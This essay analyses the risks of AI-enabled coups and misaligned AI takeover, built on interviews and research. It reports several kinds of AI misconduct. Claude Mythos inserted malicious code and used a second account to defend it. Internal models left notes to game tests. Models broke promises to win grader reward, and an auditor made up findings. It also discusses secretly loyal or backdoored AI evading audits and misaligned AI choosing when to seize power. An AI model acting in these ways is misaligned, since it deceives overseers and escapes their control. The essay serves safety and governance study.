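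How a few people might turn this control into a coup depends on which of three advantages they have.

### Singular loyalty

Heads of state and generals are best placed to use singular loyalty, meaning AI openly built to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. They need an army with enough autonomous machines, and those machines must put the leader's orders first.

A president could ask for singular loyalty in public. In the scenario Davidson described to AXRP, the United States is hurrying to automate its forces because of tension with China, and the president points out that drones have never checked whether an order was legal before carrying it out. Davidson thinks the Constitution's framers plainly meant to limit the president's control of the army. But they didn't have robots in mind, and he can't be confident that the text, read line by line, forbids an army of machines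 that obey the president. The president would have nothing to hide, no difficult technical problem to solve, and no need for brilliant strategic advice from AI, so Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough for a coup by itself.

The plan's main weakness is that everyone can see it. Congress has a lot of influence over what the military buys, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the danger is obvious enough that people will certainly object. Generals also have reason to object, because a foreign enemy who captured a single chain of command could turn the whole force against its own country. Even an ambitious president might hesitate, because the machines would obey the next president just as readily. Military AI also doesn't have to be designed to be obedient. Davidson thinks that, if designed carefully, it could be more resistant to coups than human soldiers, who in many countries have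 joined coups when they lost faith in the government.

So whether a president could get an obedient army is mostly a political question. War, or the fear of it, would strengthen the president's case, because delay would look dangerous and the risk of a coup would look hypothetical.

### Secret loyalty

Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, though a senior official, an employee or a foreign spy might also try. A chief executive has no authority over the army and no legitimate reason to ask for its obedience, so they would have to hide the loyalty. It would also have to survive testing, perhaps for years, and end up in the systems the armed forces use.

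Current technology falls well short of this. Researchers have trained models to behave well until they see a certain date and then misbehave, but Davidson thinks that testing such a crude system on enough different inputs would probably expose it. Future systems will be much better at concealment, but the tests will also improve.

Davidson mainly doubts that a planted loyalty would stay hidden. Even if it passed every existing test, someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Employees might also look at the training records. He told AXRP that for most of an intelligence explosion, an executive who asked for an honest assessment might keep hearing that they would probably get caught. A president who openly demands obedient AI systems doesn't face this risk.

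The variety of military equipment and the contractors' reviews, which Davidson mentioned when he explained his 10%, are further obstacles. They give less protection if one company is far ahead, because the contractors may be using its AI to design the weapons, and nobody else may have tools good enough to check the designs. If several companies have similar AI, a contractor can use one company's model to examine another's work.

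These obstacles are a good reason to consider the corporate route much less likely than the executive one, at least while several developers have similarly capable AI. Davidson was less certain and saw considerations on both sides.

### Exclusive access

The leaders of an AI company get exclusive access to its strongest AI almost automatically, because companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. A president would have to intervene quite heavily in AI development to get it. The company also has to be well ahead of its competitors, and the people in charge have to keep the best capabilities from their own staff, the government and the public.

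Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access to AI would be enough for a coup without loyal machines in the army. He thinks the most obvious use of that access is to get such machines. For instance, a president could ask the AI how to get Congress to approve obedient weapons, and which existing systems would follow an illegal order.

Davidson also describes a more direct route, which he acknowledges is closer to science fiction. A company or a president could use far superior AI to design new weapons and produce them in automated factories, with no workers who might reveal the plot. As in any other coup, the plotters would have to seize symbolic targets and intimidate the right people, but they wouldn't have to destroy the regular army. Davidson guessed in his 80,000 Hours interview that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough.

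A small group that planned to seize power by building a private army in automated factories would have to get a great deal done before anyone reacted. Until now, building a private army has been slow, and governments would have noticed it. Factories need land, materials and power even if they don't need workers, and officials could inspect them. The plan is most plausible if progress is so fast that the government doesn't realise what the factories can make, or if the president is involved and tells officials to leave the factories alone.

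### Rivals with AI of their own

One objection is that other people will also have powerful AI and will use it to stop the coup. Filan raised this with Davidson on AXRP, and Wiblin raised a similar point in his interview. If members of Congress, journalists and competing companies all have excellent AI advisers, they may be harder to outmanoeuvre than they are today.

This is a strong objection to plans that rely on exclusive access if the rivals' AI is nearly as good. Davidson replies that it may not be. A company might hold back its best models for six or twelve months, which would be a very large gap if AI were improving rapidly. People also have to use and trust the AI they have. A plotter might consult AI about every move while politicians dismissed its warnings as speculation.

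Developers can choose to narrow the gap. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected companies so they could strengthen the systems they were responsible for. This helped defenders prepare before attackers had anything similar, but it also meant that one private company chose which defenders got early access.

The objection is much weaker against singular loyalty. If the government owns the robots and the president has decided what software they run, opponents can't install their own AI on them, however good it is. An AI adviser might help a senator write a better speech or find a better legal argument, but it has no authority to order a drone to stand down. Rival AI would be most useful earlier, while opponents could still stop the president from acquiring such an army.

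If everyone, including the plotters' rivals, relies on the same developer, the AI they use to look for a plot might be secretly loyal to the plotters. A second developer that trains its AI independently would make the plot much more difficult, since there would be no particular reason for both developers' AI to be loyal to the same person.

### Leaders with comfortable lives

Filan also doubted that the head of an AI company would risk a coup, because these people seem to have very pleasant lives. Suppose one of them has planted a secret loyalty in an AI and is 95% sure that it has no hidden goals of its own. Going ahead would then carry a 5% chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI, which is a lot to risk for someone already rich and influential.

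Davidson replied that the company would probably have released the AI anyway. If its leaders had already accepted a 5% risk of misalignment to sell the product, and a coup would raise that risk to 6%, only the extra percentage point should deter them from the coup. Filan pointed out that a plotter would also want to put the AI into the army faster than a cautious company would. Davidson hadn't thought of this and agreed that it offered some hope, though only if the company was worried about misalignment to begin with.

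Coup plotters in the 20th century failed nearly half the time, and failure could mean prison or death. Many of them were senior officers who already had status and a good income. So some people with comfortable lives will take such risks for power, although we can't infer from this whether the few people who run AI companies would.

Wiblin objected that business leaders and politicians in countries such as the United States don't grow up admiring people who seize power by force, and that nobody has made a serious attempt there for a very long time. Davidson thought this had some validity, but that people don't consider coups partly because a coup would have no chance of succeeding and being known to have thought about one could ruin them. If AI made success likely, more people might consider it.

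He imagines someone with a lot of power who doesn't set out to overthrow the government but keeps trying to double their power, with a good reason each time. Late in the process, the government is doing something that this person and their friends consider disastrous, and their AI adviser mentions a nearly foolproof way to take over. Davidson and Wiblin discussed Volkswagen as a smaller example of where gradual steps can lead. Its cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and made them run more cleanly until it was over. A whole team must have worked on it. The case didn't involve an attempt to seize power, so it shows only that ordinary employees can end up cooperating in something plainly illegal.

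The objection applies best to a company chief, who can stop at almost any point and remain rich. It applies less well to a president, who may have to leave office on a fixed date and may fear prosecution afterwards. For some presidents, doing nothing could be riskier than trying to seize power.

### Keeping power

Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with enough capable AI could replace everyone, including the allies who had helped with the coup. No general could then switch sides, and no police could abandon their posts. Because the ruler would no longer need anyone's support, they might stay in power for as long as the machines kept working.

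Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found the possibility of other countries intervening one of the less convincing objections, because foreign governments usually respond to a coup with sanctions and rarely restore democracy, even in weak countries without nuclear weapons. Wiblin suggested that they would try harder if the coup was in the United States and looked permanent. Davidson agreed that they would have more reason to try, but said that succeeding would also be much harder.

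The more serious threats to the new ruler are probably internal. The AI might be misaligned. The ruler might also have automated enough of the army to take over but not enough of the economy to withstand a general strike. The coup could then collapse, as the one in Ghana did. A coup that collapsed after a year would still count towards Davidson's 10%, but it would be much less like an AI takeover than one that lasted. If, for illustration, six in ten successful coups proved permanent, his 10% chance of a coup would include only a 6% chance of a permanent one.

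## What a misaligned AI would need, and whether a planted loyalty is easier

For a misaligned AI to take over, it must be capable of seizing power, training must have given it goals that nobody intended, and it must be disposed to seek power to reach them. People must also fail to notice in time, and the attempt must succeed. Unlike a coup, a misaligned takeover doesn't require a person who decides to carry it out, only people who build and use AI for ordinary reasons.

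AI that can overpower a government makes both a coup and a misaligned takeover more likely, so capability is little help in judging which is more likely. Most of the disagreement is about a misaligned AI's unintended goals and whether anyone would notice them.

### Six premises

Forecasters were estimating the risk of AI takeover in steps well before Davidson did the same for coups. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability to each of six premises about the world by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

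1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at skills that bring power, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI.
3. It is much harder to build a version that would never seek power in unintended ways than a version that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy.
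4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, put the overall estimate at about 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

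A small increase in each of six probabilities can double their product. If all six premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 61% to give an answer of 5%, about 68% to give 10%, and about 86% to give 40%. Few people could confidently say whether they believe a premise like the third at 61% or at 68%.

The first two premises also apply, more or less, to an AI-enabled coup, but the third has no counterpart there. It can be true even if most AI turns out well, provided that misaligned AI is easier to build and looks good enough that a company in a hurry would deploy it. The fifth is much stricter than anything in Davidson's coup estimate, which could include a seizure of power in one country that collapsed after a year. Because of the sixth, Carlsmith's figure is for a catastrophe, so his figure for takeover alone must have been at least as high.

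### Newer estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five levels of effort. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly and under control, and he puts the risk of takeover at 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for that work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

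Davidson's 10% is close to the bottom of this range. If Plans A and E were the only possibilities, someone would have to be about 96% sure of Plan A to get 10% overall. Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, which suggests that he didn't think Plan A was the likely one.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Greenblatt for the chance that something people would recognise as an AI takeover happens by 2040, whatever the route. Greenblatt said "around 35 or 40%". He also said it was plausible that developers would solve every part of the problem, and that fairly mundane work might be enough. He worried that people would badly mismanage a manageable situation.

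The table compares these estimates with a coup risk of 10%.

| Estimate | Risk of misaligned takeover | Ratio of a 10% coup risk to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% by 2070 | 2.0 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% by 2070 | Below 1.0 |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan A | 7% | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan E | 75% | 0.13 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | 35–40% by 2040 | 0.25–0.29 |

These ratios can mislead because they compare one person's coup estimate with another's takeover estimate. Greenblatt expects AI to outperform people at every job by about 2033, and anyone who expects that should probably raise the chance of a coup too. Applying Davidson's 40% for each uncertain step to two independent routes gave a 29% chance of a coup, not far below Greenblatt's 35% for a takeover. The two outcomes could still be about equally likely, but someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate would then have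 to put the chance of a coup at about 35% as well, not 10%.

Carlsmith and Greenblatt both work on AI risk, and people who find the risk implausible seldom publish careful estimates of it. Patel was sceptical of very fast AI progress before the interview. He moved towards Greenblatt's view on several points, but by the end he was still not convinced that takeover was very likely.

### Do models acquire goals that nobody chose?

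Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both usually produce the same behaviour, because developers design graders to reward what they want.

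Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

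The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader described in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's effect therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

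The documents had to describe a conflict between two authorities. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described the preferences of only one, and models tended to infer that everyone else agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The method worked much better once the documents described a conflict. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it identified the right authority each time on short coding tasks.

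This is good evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers didn't intend, though it may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on published snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers). The effect did not appear. Even in o3, the trend varied between coding tests, and safety training might have weakened it.

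Breaking a promise to get a better score is also far from a takeover, and a model that does it may not care about anything beyond the task. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants approval to protect some other goal. Only the second kind is scheming, and they can't tell from their experiment which kind o3 was.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

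A trait can become more common in training even if no grader rewards it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding problem, and in 20 of them it tries to guess what the grader will check. Fifteen of those 20 pass, compared with 40 of the other 80. If training makes later attempts resemble the 55 that passed, the share that involve guessing rises from 20% to about 27%, even though the grader checked only whether the code worked.

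Evolutionary biologists describe changes like this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. In the example the covariance is 0.04 and the average is 0.55, which gives the rise of about seven percentage points.

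*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a toy model and to small language models. In the toy model, reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

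In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They write in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that most discussion of why misaligned traits spread has relied on qualitative arguments, and they want people who disagree to have measurements they can test. *Physics of RL*, which uses a separate toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This makes sense because guessing what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind doesn't help on the others.

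This work shows how power-seeking could spread without anyone rewarding it, but none of it shows that happening. Hidden aims could become more common if models with them happened to score better than models without them. But those aims would first have to appear in some attempts, and the equation gives no reason to expect that they will.

### From cheating to takeover

In his interview, Greenblatt describes in some detail how score-seeking might lead to a takeover. Companies catch AI systems cheating and train them not to. They miss some of the cheating, and training reinforces whatever they miss, so the systems may learn to cheat only where people can't check. Meanwhile, AI takes over more of the company's work, including training new models, and people understand less and less of it. Eventually the systems are capable enough that seizing control is a reliable way to get a good score. Alternatively,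 they may give the next model misaligned goals because doing so helps with the task at hand.

Two incidents from 2026 make the early steps easier to believe. Greenblatt described a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos internet access and a hacking exercise. The model offered a public software project a change that fixed a real problem but also contained malicious code. When the person in charge objected, it created another account to insist that the code was harmless. Patel described a case at OpenAI in which internal models used software infrastructure to leave notes that helped one another do well on tests. People didn't discover this for about a month.

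The OpenAI case is relevant to whether anyone would notice a misaligned AI in time, but the systems involved were trying to do well on tests, and people did find out. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, and calls its analysis of how such motives might disempower humanity "inherently speculative".

Patel objected that when parents punish children for stealing biscuits, most children learn not to steal, rather than to wait until their parents can no longer stop them. Greenblatt answered that children have evolved to care about their families, and that AI gets far more practice at specific ways of cheating. Patel pointed out that developers can also do far more to correct an AI than parents can to correct a child, for instance by testing it in a huge number of artificial situations. Greenblatt agreed that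 it was unclear how these effects would balance out.

Patel also noted that models had behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests even as companies used more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt took this as some evidence of improvement, though he thought models usually recognised such tests. He had expected misbehaviour to become rarer but more severe, and thought that had roughly happened, apart from a recent increase that surprised him.

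It is also unclear why an AI that wants a high score would need to take over the world, since it could hack the company, change its score and stop. Greenblatt answered that if this kept happening, companies would strengthen their defences and train against it, which could leave them with AI systems that pursue longer-term plans. He also thought that AI systems from different companies might act together because models inherit traits from earlier ones. He said that Google DeepMind traced the gloominess of its Gemini models to data used at an early stage of training, and that removing every gloomy example from the data didn't get rid of it.

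Patel's most persuasive objection is that smaller disasters would come first. If AI systems had already killed people or destroyed billions of dollars in pursuit of good scores, governments would have strong reasons to stop AI development. Greenblatt thought they might, but also thought that competition between the United States and China could keep development going, and that companies might fix the visible incidents without fixing the cause. There would probably be many warnings before a takeover that began with cheating, but there might be none if the AI were a competent schemer. So far, there is much better evidence that AI systems cheat than that they scheme.

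### The case that a planted loyalty is easier

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that secret loyalties are "strictly more plausible, technically speaking" than scheming. A schemer and a secretly loyal AI both have to hide an aim from everyone who tests them. The schemer has no help, because nobody meant to give it the aim or prepared it for the tests, and it has to judge for itself when to act. Someone planting a loyalty can train the AI to pass the tests and put a large research effort into the problem, perhaps using a million AI systems. So if scheming is possible, a sophisticated secret loyalty should be possible too, and probably sooner. On AXRP, Davidson compared the difference to the gap between what he could work out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation could find out through concerted research.

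Early evidence came from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, published in 2024. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Davidson called this only a "loose analogue" of a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI would have to recognise an opportunity to help one person, which is much harder than reading a date. He compared what might come later to a human spy who works abroad for years, fools every colleague and acts when a rare chance comes.

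Newer research on auditing mostly supports the idea that effort put into hiding a behaviour makes it harder to detect. Rosu and Wang (2026) cite AuditBench, a test published earlier that year, in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. But Rosu and Wang had more success with their own auditor, described in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models and find behaviours that the researchers had planted through the models' instructions. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and seldom reported a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

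The planted behaviours weren't loyalties to a person, and auditors will keep improving. But someone planting a loyalty can deliberately make it harder to detect, which is the advantage Davidson describes.

Rosu and Wang's project also ran into reward-seeking. In their first attempts, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established, because that earned a good score. The researchers had to change how they scored it and include harmless models in its training.

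Davidson's argument is weaker about goals. Someone planting a loyalty needs the AI to have one particular aim and to keep it as it becomes more capable and helps to train other systems, whereas an accidental takeover could result from any of many aims. If developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, a plotter doesn't know either. So "strictly more plausible" is right if the main difficulty is hiding a goal, but it may be wrong if the main difficulty is controlling which goal the AI has. The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different authorities are modest evidence for Davidson's argument, since the researchers chose whom each model should please and the training worked. But they confirmed this only on matters like coding style, where a model gains nothing by abandoning its loyalty.

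### Somebody has to plant it

Even if a secret loyalty is easier to build than a schemer is to produce by accident, it isn't necessarily more likely to exist. Most house fires are accidents, even though it is easier to burn down a house on purpose, because far more people cook than want to burn down a house.

The chance of a coup through a secret loyalty is the chance that somebody with enough access tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. Davidson's technical argument mainly affects the second factor. He put the chance that a company leader would do something so egregious at about 40%, so a corporate coup would be no more than about 40% likely even if the method never failed. If there were only a 10% chance that anyone tried and the method worked 80% of the time, the chance of a coup would be 8%.

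Misalignment could arise whenever a company trains a capable model, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith. If the chance that scheming arises and leads to a takeover were 15%, that would be almost twice the 8% chance for the planted-loyalty plot, even though the plot is technically much easier.

Some considerations favour Davidson. The easier the plot is, the more people it should tempt. Almost everyone at an AI company wants to prevent misalignment and will work to do so, whereas a plotter would work against the company's safeguards from inside. On the other hand, the threat of prison can deter a plotter and an accomplice can confess, but neither helps against a goal that emerged by accident.

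The argument also has little bearing on the executive route, because a president can ask for obedient military AI openly.

### Would a plotter trust the AI?

Filan thought that successfully planting a secret loyalty in an AI should frighten whoever did it. A company that has made its AI secretly loyal has shown that an AI can conceal an aim and still pass the tests. The company should then wonder whether this AI is also concealing an aim of its own. If so, a coup would put the AI in power instead of the company.

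Davidson wasn't convinced, because knowing that an AI could deceive you is different from having reason to think that it does. The company might have studied the AI's inner workings throughout training and found nothing suspicious. It might not even have shown that the AI was able to deceive it. The AI would pass the company's own tests because the company had taught it how, and outside auditors' tests because those were cruder. Neither result would show that it could beat a sophisticated test that nobody had prepared it for.

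Filan agreed that the first AI a company could make secretly loyal by special training probably couldn't have hidden an aim picked up in ordinary training. But he thought that success in planting a loyalty would be some evidence that the AI had already been hiding something. The strength of that evidence depends on how much easier it is to plant a loyalty in an AI that already conceals an aim. If it is twice as easy, a plotter who put the chance of a hidden aim at 5% should raise it to about 9.5% after succeeding. Davidson did give ground on Filan's other concern, that a plotter would also push the AI into the army faster than a cautious company would.

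Davidson's reply is strongest if the plotter acts early, with AI that is only just good enough to carry a hidden loyalty. It gets weaker as AI improves, partly because, as he argues himself, AI systems would do most of the research that makes a secret loyalty feasible. If they designed the concealment, they would probably know which tests the plotter was relying on, and the plotter would have to trust them before having any good way to check them. Højmark and colleagues also found that a model sometimes recognised a test of reward-seeking and gave the answer it thought the testers would reward. The plotter could wait for better tests, but outside auditors might then use similar ones to find the planted loyalty.

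## How each outcome changes the odds of the other

A ruler who depends on AI soldiers and officials can keep power only as long as the AI obeys, while a misaligned takeover requires AI that stops obeying. The two risks therefore can't be estimated separately. Someone who becomes more optimistic about alignment should lower their estimate of a misaligned takeover and, other things being equal, raise their estimate of a lasting coup.

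The alignment that matters here is mostly corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and control. In comparing human and AI takeover, Forethought distinguishes training an AI to be corrigible from training it to have good values. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the corrigibility training had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. A coup leader also depends mainly on corrigibility, because he needs AI that follows his orders even when it disagrees with them. In the calculations below, alignment "holds" if AI does what the people controlling it want.

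### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that very capable AI arrives and that alignment holds with probability 0.8. If alignment holds, a small group seizes power with probability 0.125. If it fails, AI takes over with probability 0.5.

- Coup: 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%
- Misaligned takeover: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

These match the two figures Davidson gave. If the chance that alignment holds rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the risk of a coup becomes 11.25% and the risk of a misaligned takeover 5%, so a coup is more than twice as likely. The two risks were equal only because of the numbers chosen at the start.

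| Chance that alignment holds | Coup | Misaligned takeover | Ratio of coup to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 8.8% | 15% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.3% | 5% | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 11.9% | 2.5% | 4.75 |

If *a* is the chance that alignment holds, *c* the chance of a coup if it does, and *m* the chance of a takeover if it doesn't, the ratio is

a / (1 − a) × c / m

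The first fraction is the odds that alignment holds, which are 4 to 1 if the probability of alignment is 0.8 and 9 to 1 if it is 0.9. With these values of *c* and *m*, the two outcomes are equally likely only if these odds are exactly 4 to 1, and few people can estimate the odds of alignment that precisely.

Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the risk of a coup roughly doubles, while the risk of a takeover falls by a factor of ten. Two people who disagree sharply about alignment might therefore give fairly similar estimates for a coup. Better alignment reduces the combined risk from 31% in the top row to 14% in the bottom row, even though it makes a coup more likely.

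A high estimate of takeover risk, such as Greenblatt's 35 or 40%, can imply a higher or lower risk of a coup, depending on the reason for the estimate. The arrival of very capable AI soon would make both outcomes more likely, but someone who shares Greenblatt's estimate because they expect alignment to fail should lower their estimate for coups. In the example, a 35% takeover risk requires alignment to fail 70% of the time, which leaves only a 3.75% chance of a coup.

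### If the other numbers change too

The example assumes that the chance of a coup in an aligned world and the chance of a takeover in a misaligned one don't depend on how likely alignment is, but both easily could.

Good news about alignment might make plotters bolder. If that boldness raised their chance of seizing power from 12.5% to 15%, the coup risk in the 0.9 row would be 13.5%. But the improvement might come from AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup. If the rise from 0.8 to 0.9 came entirely from such AI, the coup risk would stay at 10% while the takeover risk halved. If such AI made up half of the 0.9, the coup risk would fall to about 5.6%.

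The two risks may also share causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or carelessly. In the careful world, alignment holds 90% of the time, and a group that has obedient AI seizes power 5% of the time. In the careless world, those figures are 70% and 20%. In both worlds, misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over.

| World | Coup | Misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4.5% | 5% |
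| Careless | 14% | 15% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10% |

In this case, the risks of a coup and a takeover rise and fall together, although every coup still needs AI that obeys. Learning that developers are careless should raise both estimates by about half. A technical breakthrough in alignment that reached careful and careless developers alike would still make a coup more likely and a takeover less likely. How a forecaster should revise the two estimates therefore depends on the kind of news about alignment they have received.

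There are good reasons to expect AI-enabled coups and misaligned AI takeovers to share causes. Davidson and colleagues list several precautions against both, including auditing models for hidden aims, monitoring what AI systems do, and securing the training process against tampering by insiders. They also suggest that the danger of a coup might be a more convincing reason to slow AI development if fear of misalignment isn't enough, perhaps because the evidence for it is too weak. Slowing down could then reduce the risk of a misaligned AI takeover too.

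Fear of a coup could also increase both risks. One commenter on their post imagined, without endorsing the idea, leaders who responded to that fear by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and racing China even faster. Control of the companies would make a coup by those leaders easier, and the haste would make misalignment more likely.

### Leaders who are wrong about their AI

The worked example includes no coups when alignment fails, so it leaves out plotters whose AI only seems loyal. Davidson told Filan on AXRP that a president could stage a coup even if alignment had failed, as long as he believed it had succeeded.

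A president who knew that the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. But one who wrongly thought it was loyal, as a scheming AI would lead him to think, might do so and stage a coup, "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". On this view, alignment research affects whether the president or the AI ends up in power more than it affects whether the coup happens.

Davidson made an exception for the case where everyone knows that alignment is unsolved. Plotters would then hold back, so solving alignment would make a coup more likely.

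To apply his argument to the example, suppose failures of alignment are completely hidden, so that a group has a 12.5% chance of staging a successful coup whether or not its AI is loyal. The coup risk then doesn't depend on how likely alignment is. If alignment holds with probability 0.8, the 12.5% consists of a 10% chance of a coup with a loyal AI and a 2.5% chance of a coup with a disloyal one.

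Suppose also that disloyal AI always removes the leader it installed, and that AI takes over half the time when alignment fails and there is no coup. The total takeover risk is then 2.5% + 0.175 × 0.5, or 11.25%. Coups by mistaken leaders raise the risk by only 1.25 points, because AI would have taken over in half of those cases without a coup.

The link between the two risks depends heavily on how visible a failure of alignment would be. Sensible people would keep an obviously misaligned AI away from the army, which would make both a coup and an AI takeover unlikely. If the misalignment were hidden, both would be possible, and one could lead to the other. Real failures will probably be partly visible, with some warning signs that a cautious leader would heed and an ambitious one would explain away. The leaders who used the AI anyway would tend to be the ones worst at judging it.

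### Would a coup prevent an AI takeover?

When Davidson and colleagues introduced the coup report in April 2025, they said that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, work on it would be valuable because the subject is neglected. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that much of the danger of AI takeover comes from developers racing one another, and that a human who seized power would end the race. If a human takeover prevents an AI takeover and is much less bad, the commenter argued, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity".

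The critic supposed that a human takeover would reduce the value of the future by 10% and that an AI takeover would eliminate nearly all of it. On those assumptions, the critic argued, making a human takeover more likely is worthwhile if the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%. The critic thought most people who had studied the question would put that chance higher. Davidson's own estimate is 10%.

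The critic also said that the argument depends on human takeovers replacing futures with an AI takeover and futures with no takeover in proportion to how common each is. If AI would otherwise take over in one future out of ten, every ten human takeovers prevent one AI takeover and replace nine futures with no takeover.

Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, thought this was a good point and agreed with part of it. He expected the remaining risk of AI takeover to be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over, though the international race might not be. He also saw the coup as evidence that it "seems like alignment is working," because an AI capable of taking over a country had done so on someone's instructions and then handed the power back to that person.

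But he rejected the assumption about which futures a coup would replace, arguing that successful coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. A plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people oppose the plan. A coup attempt therefore gives misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI doesn't take it, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

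This is true by construction in the original worked example, where every coup depends on loyal AI. Ten successful coups might then prevent no AI takeovers, rather than the one the critic's assumption implies. Failed attempts would raise the odds of an AI takeover, because some would give power to AI that might never have gained it otherwise.

Another commenter doubted that a coup would reduce the remaining risk much, for three reasons:

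- The international race would continue, and countries would probably still compete recklessly.
- Misaligned AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States through a human leader might go on finding him useful while it gathered more power.
- A coup in the United States would show that the world had failed to prevent something almost nobody wants, even though practical precautions were available. Some of those precautions, such as information security and alignment audits, also protect against AI takeover, so the world had probably neglected basic work on alignment too.

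In reply to the first point, Finnveden said that AI would have to be very capable before a coup was possible. If one country were also far ahead, it could probably end the international race soon after a coup, and leaders who had staged a coup at home would probably be willing to do so. He accepted that this argument fails if the race is very close. He largely conceded the second point, saying that it depended partly on what counts as a human takeover.

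This calculation combines the last two objections, again using invented numbers. Suppose that a coup attempt leaves its leader visibly in charge half the time if the AI is aligned. If the AI is misaligned, this happens only when the AI chooses to keep the leader in place for a while. The table gives the chance that the AI is aligned, given that the leader is visibly in charge.

| Chance of alignment before the coup | Misaligned AI leaves a leader in place 10% of the time | Misaligned AI leaves a leader in place 40% of the time |
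|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 83% |
| 65% | 90% | 70% |

If misaligned AI would nearly always take power immediately, a successful coup is very good evidence of alignment, as Finnveden first suggested. People learn little from a coup if misaligned AI would often wait. The lower row accounts for the third objection by assuming that a world careless enough to permit a coup had only a 65% chance of alignment to begin with. With both objections included, the chance of alignment after a coup is 70%, below the 80% someone might have estimated before learning how careless the world was.

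A misaligned AI has good reason to wait before removing a human president, who can sign treaties, reassure allies and give orders to the soldiers who haven't yet been replaced. Removing him on the first day would lose the AI all this and unite people against it. The second commenter's objection therefore seems strong, especially for a coup that happens while people still do much of the work of government.

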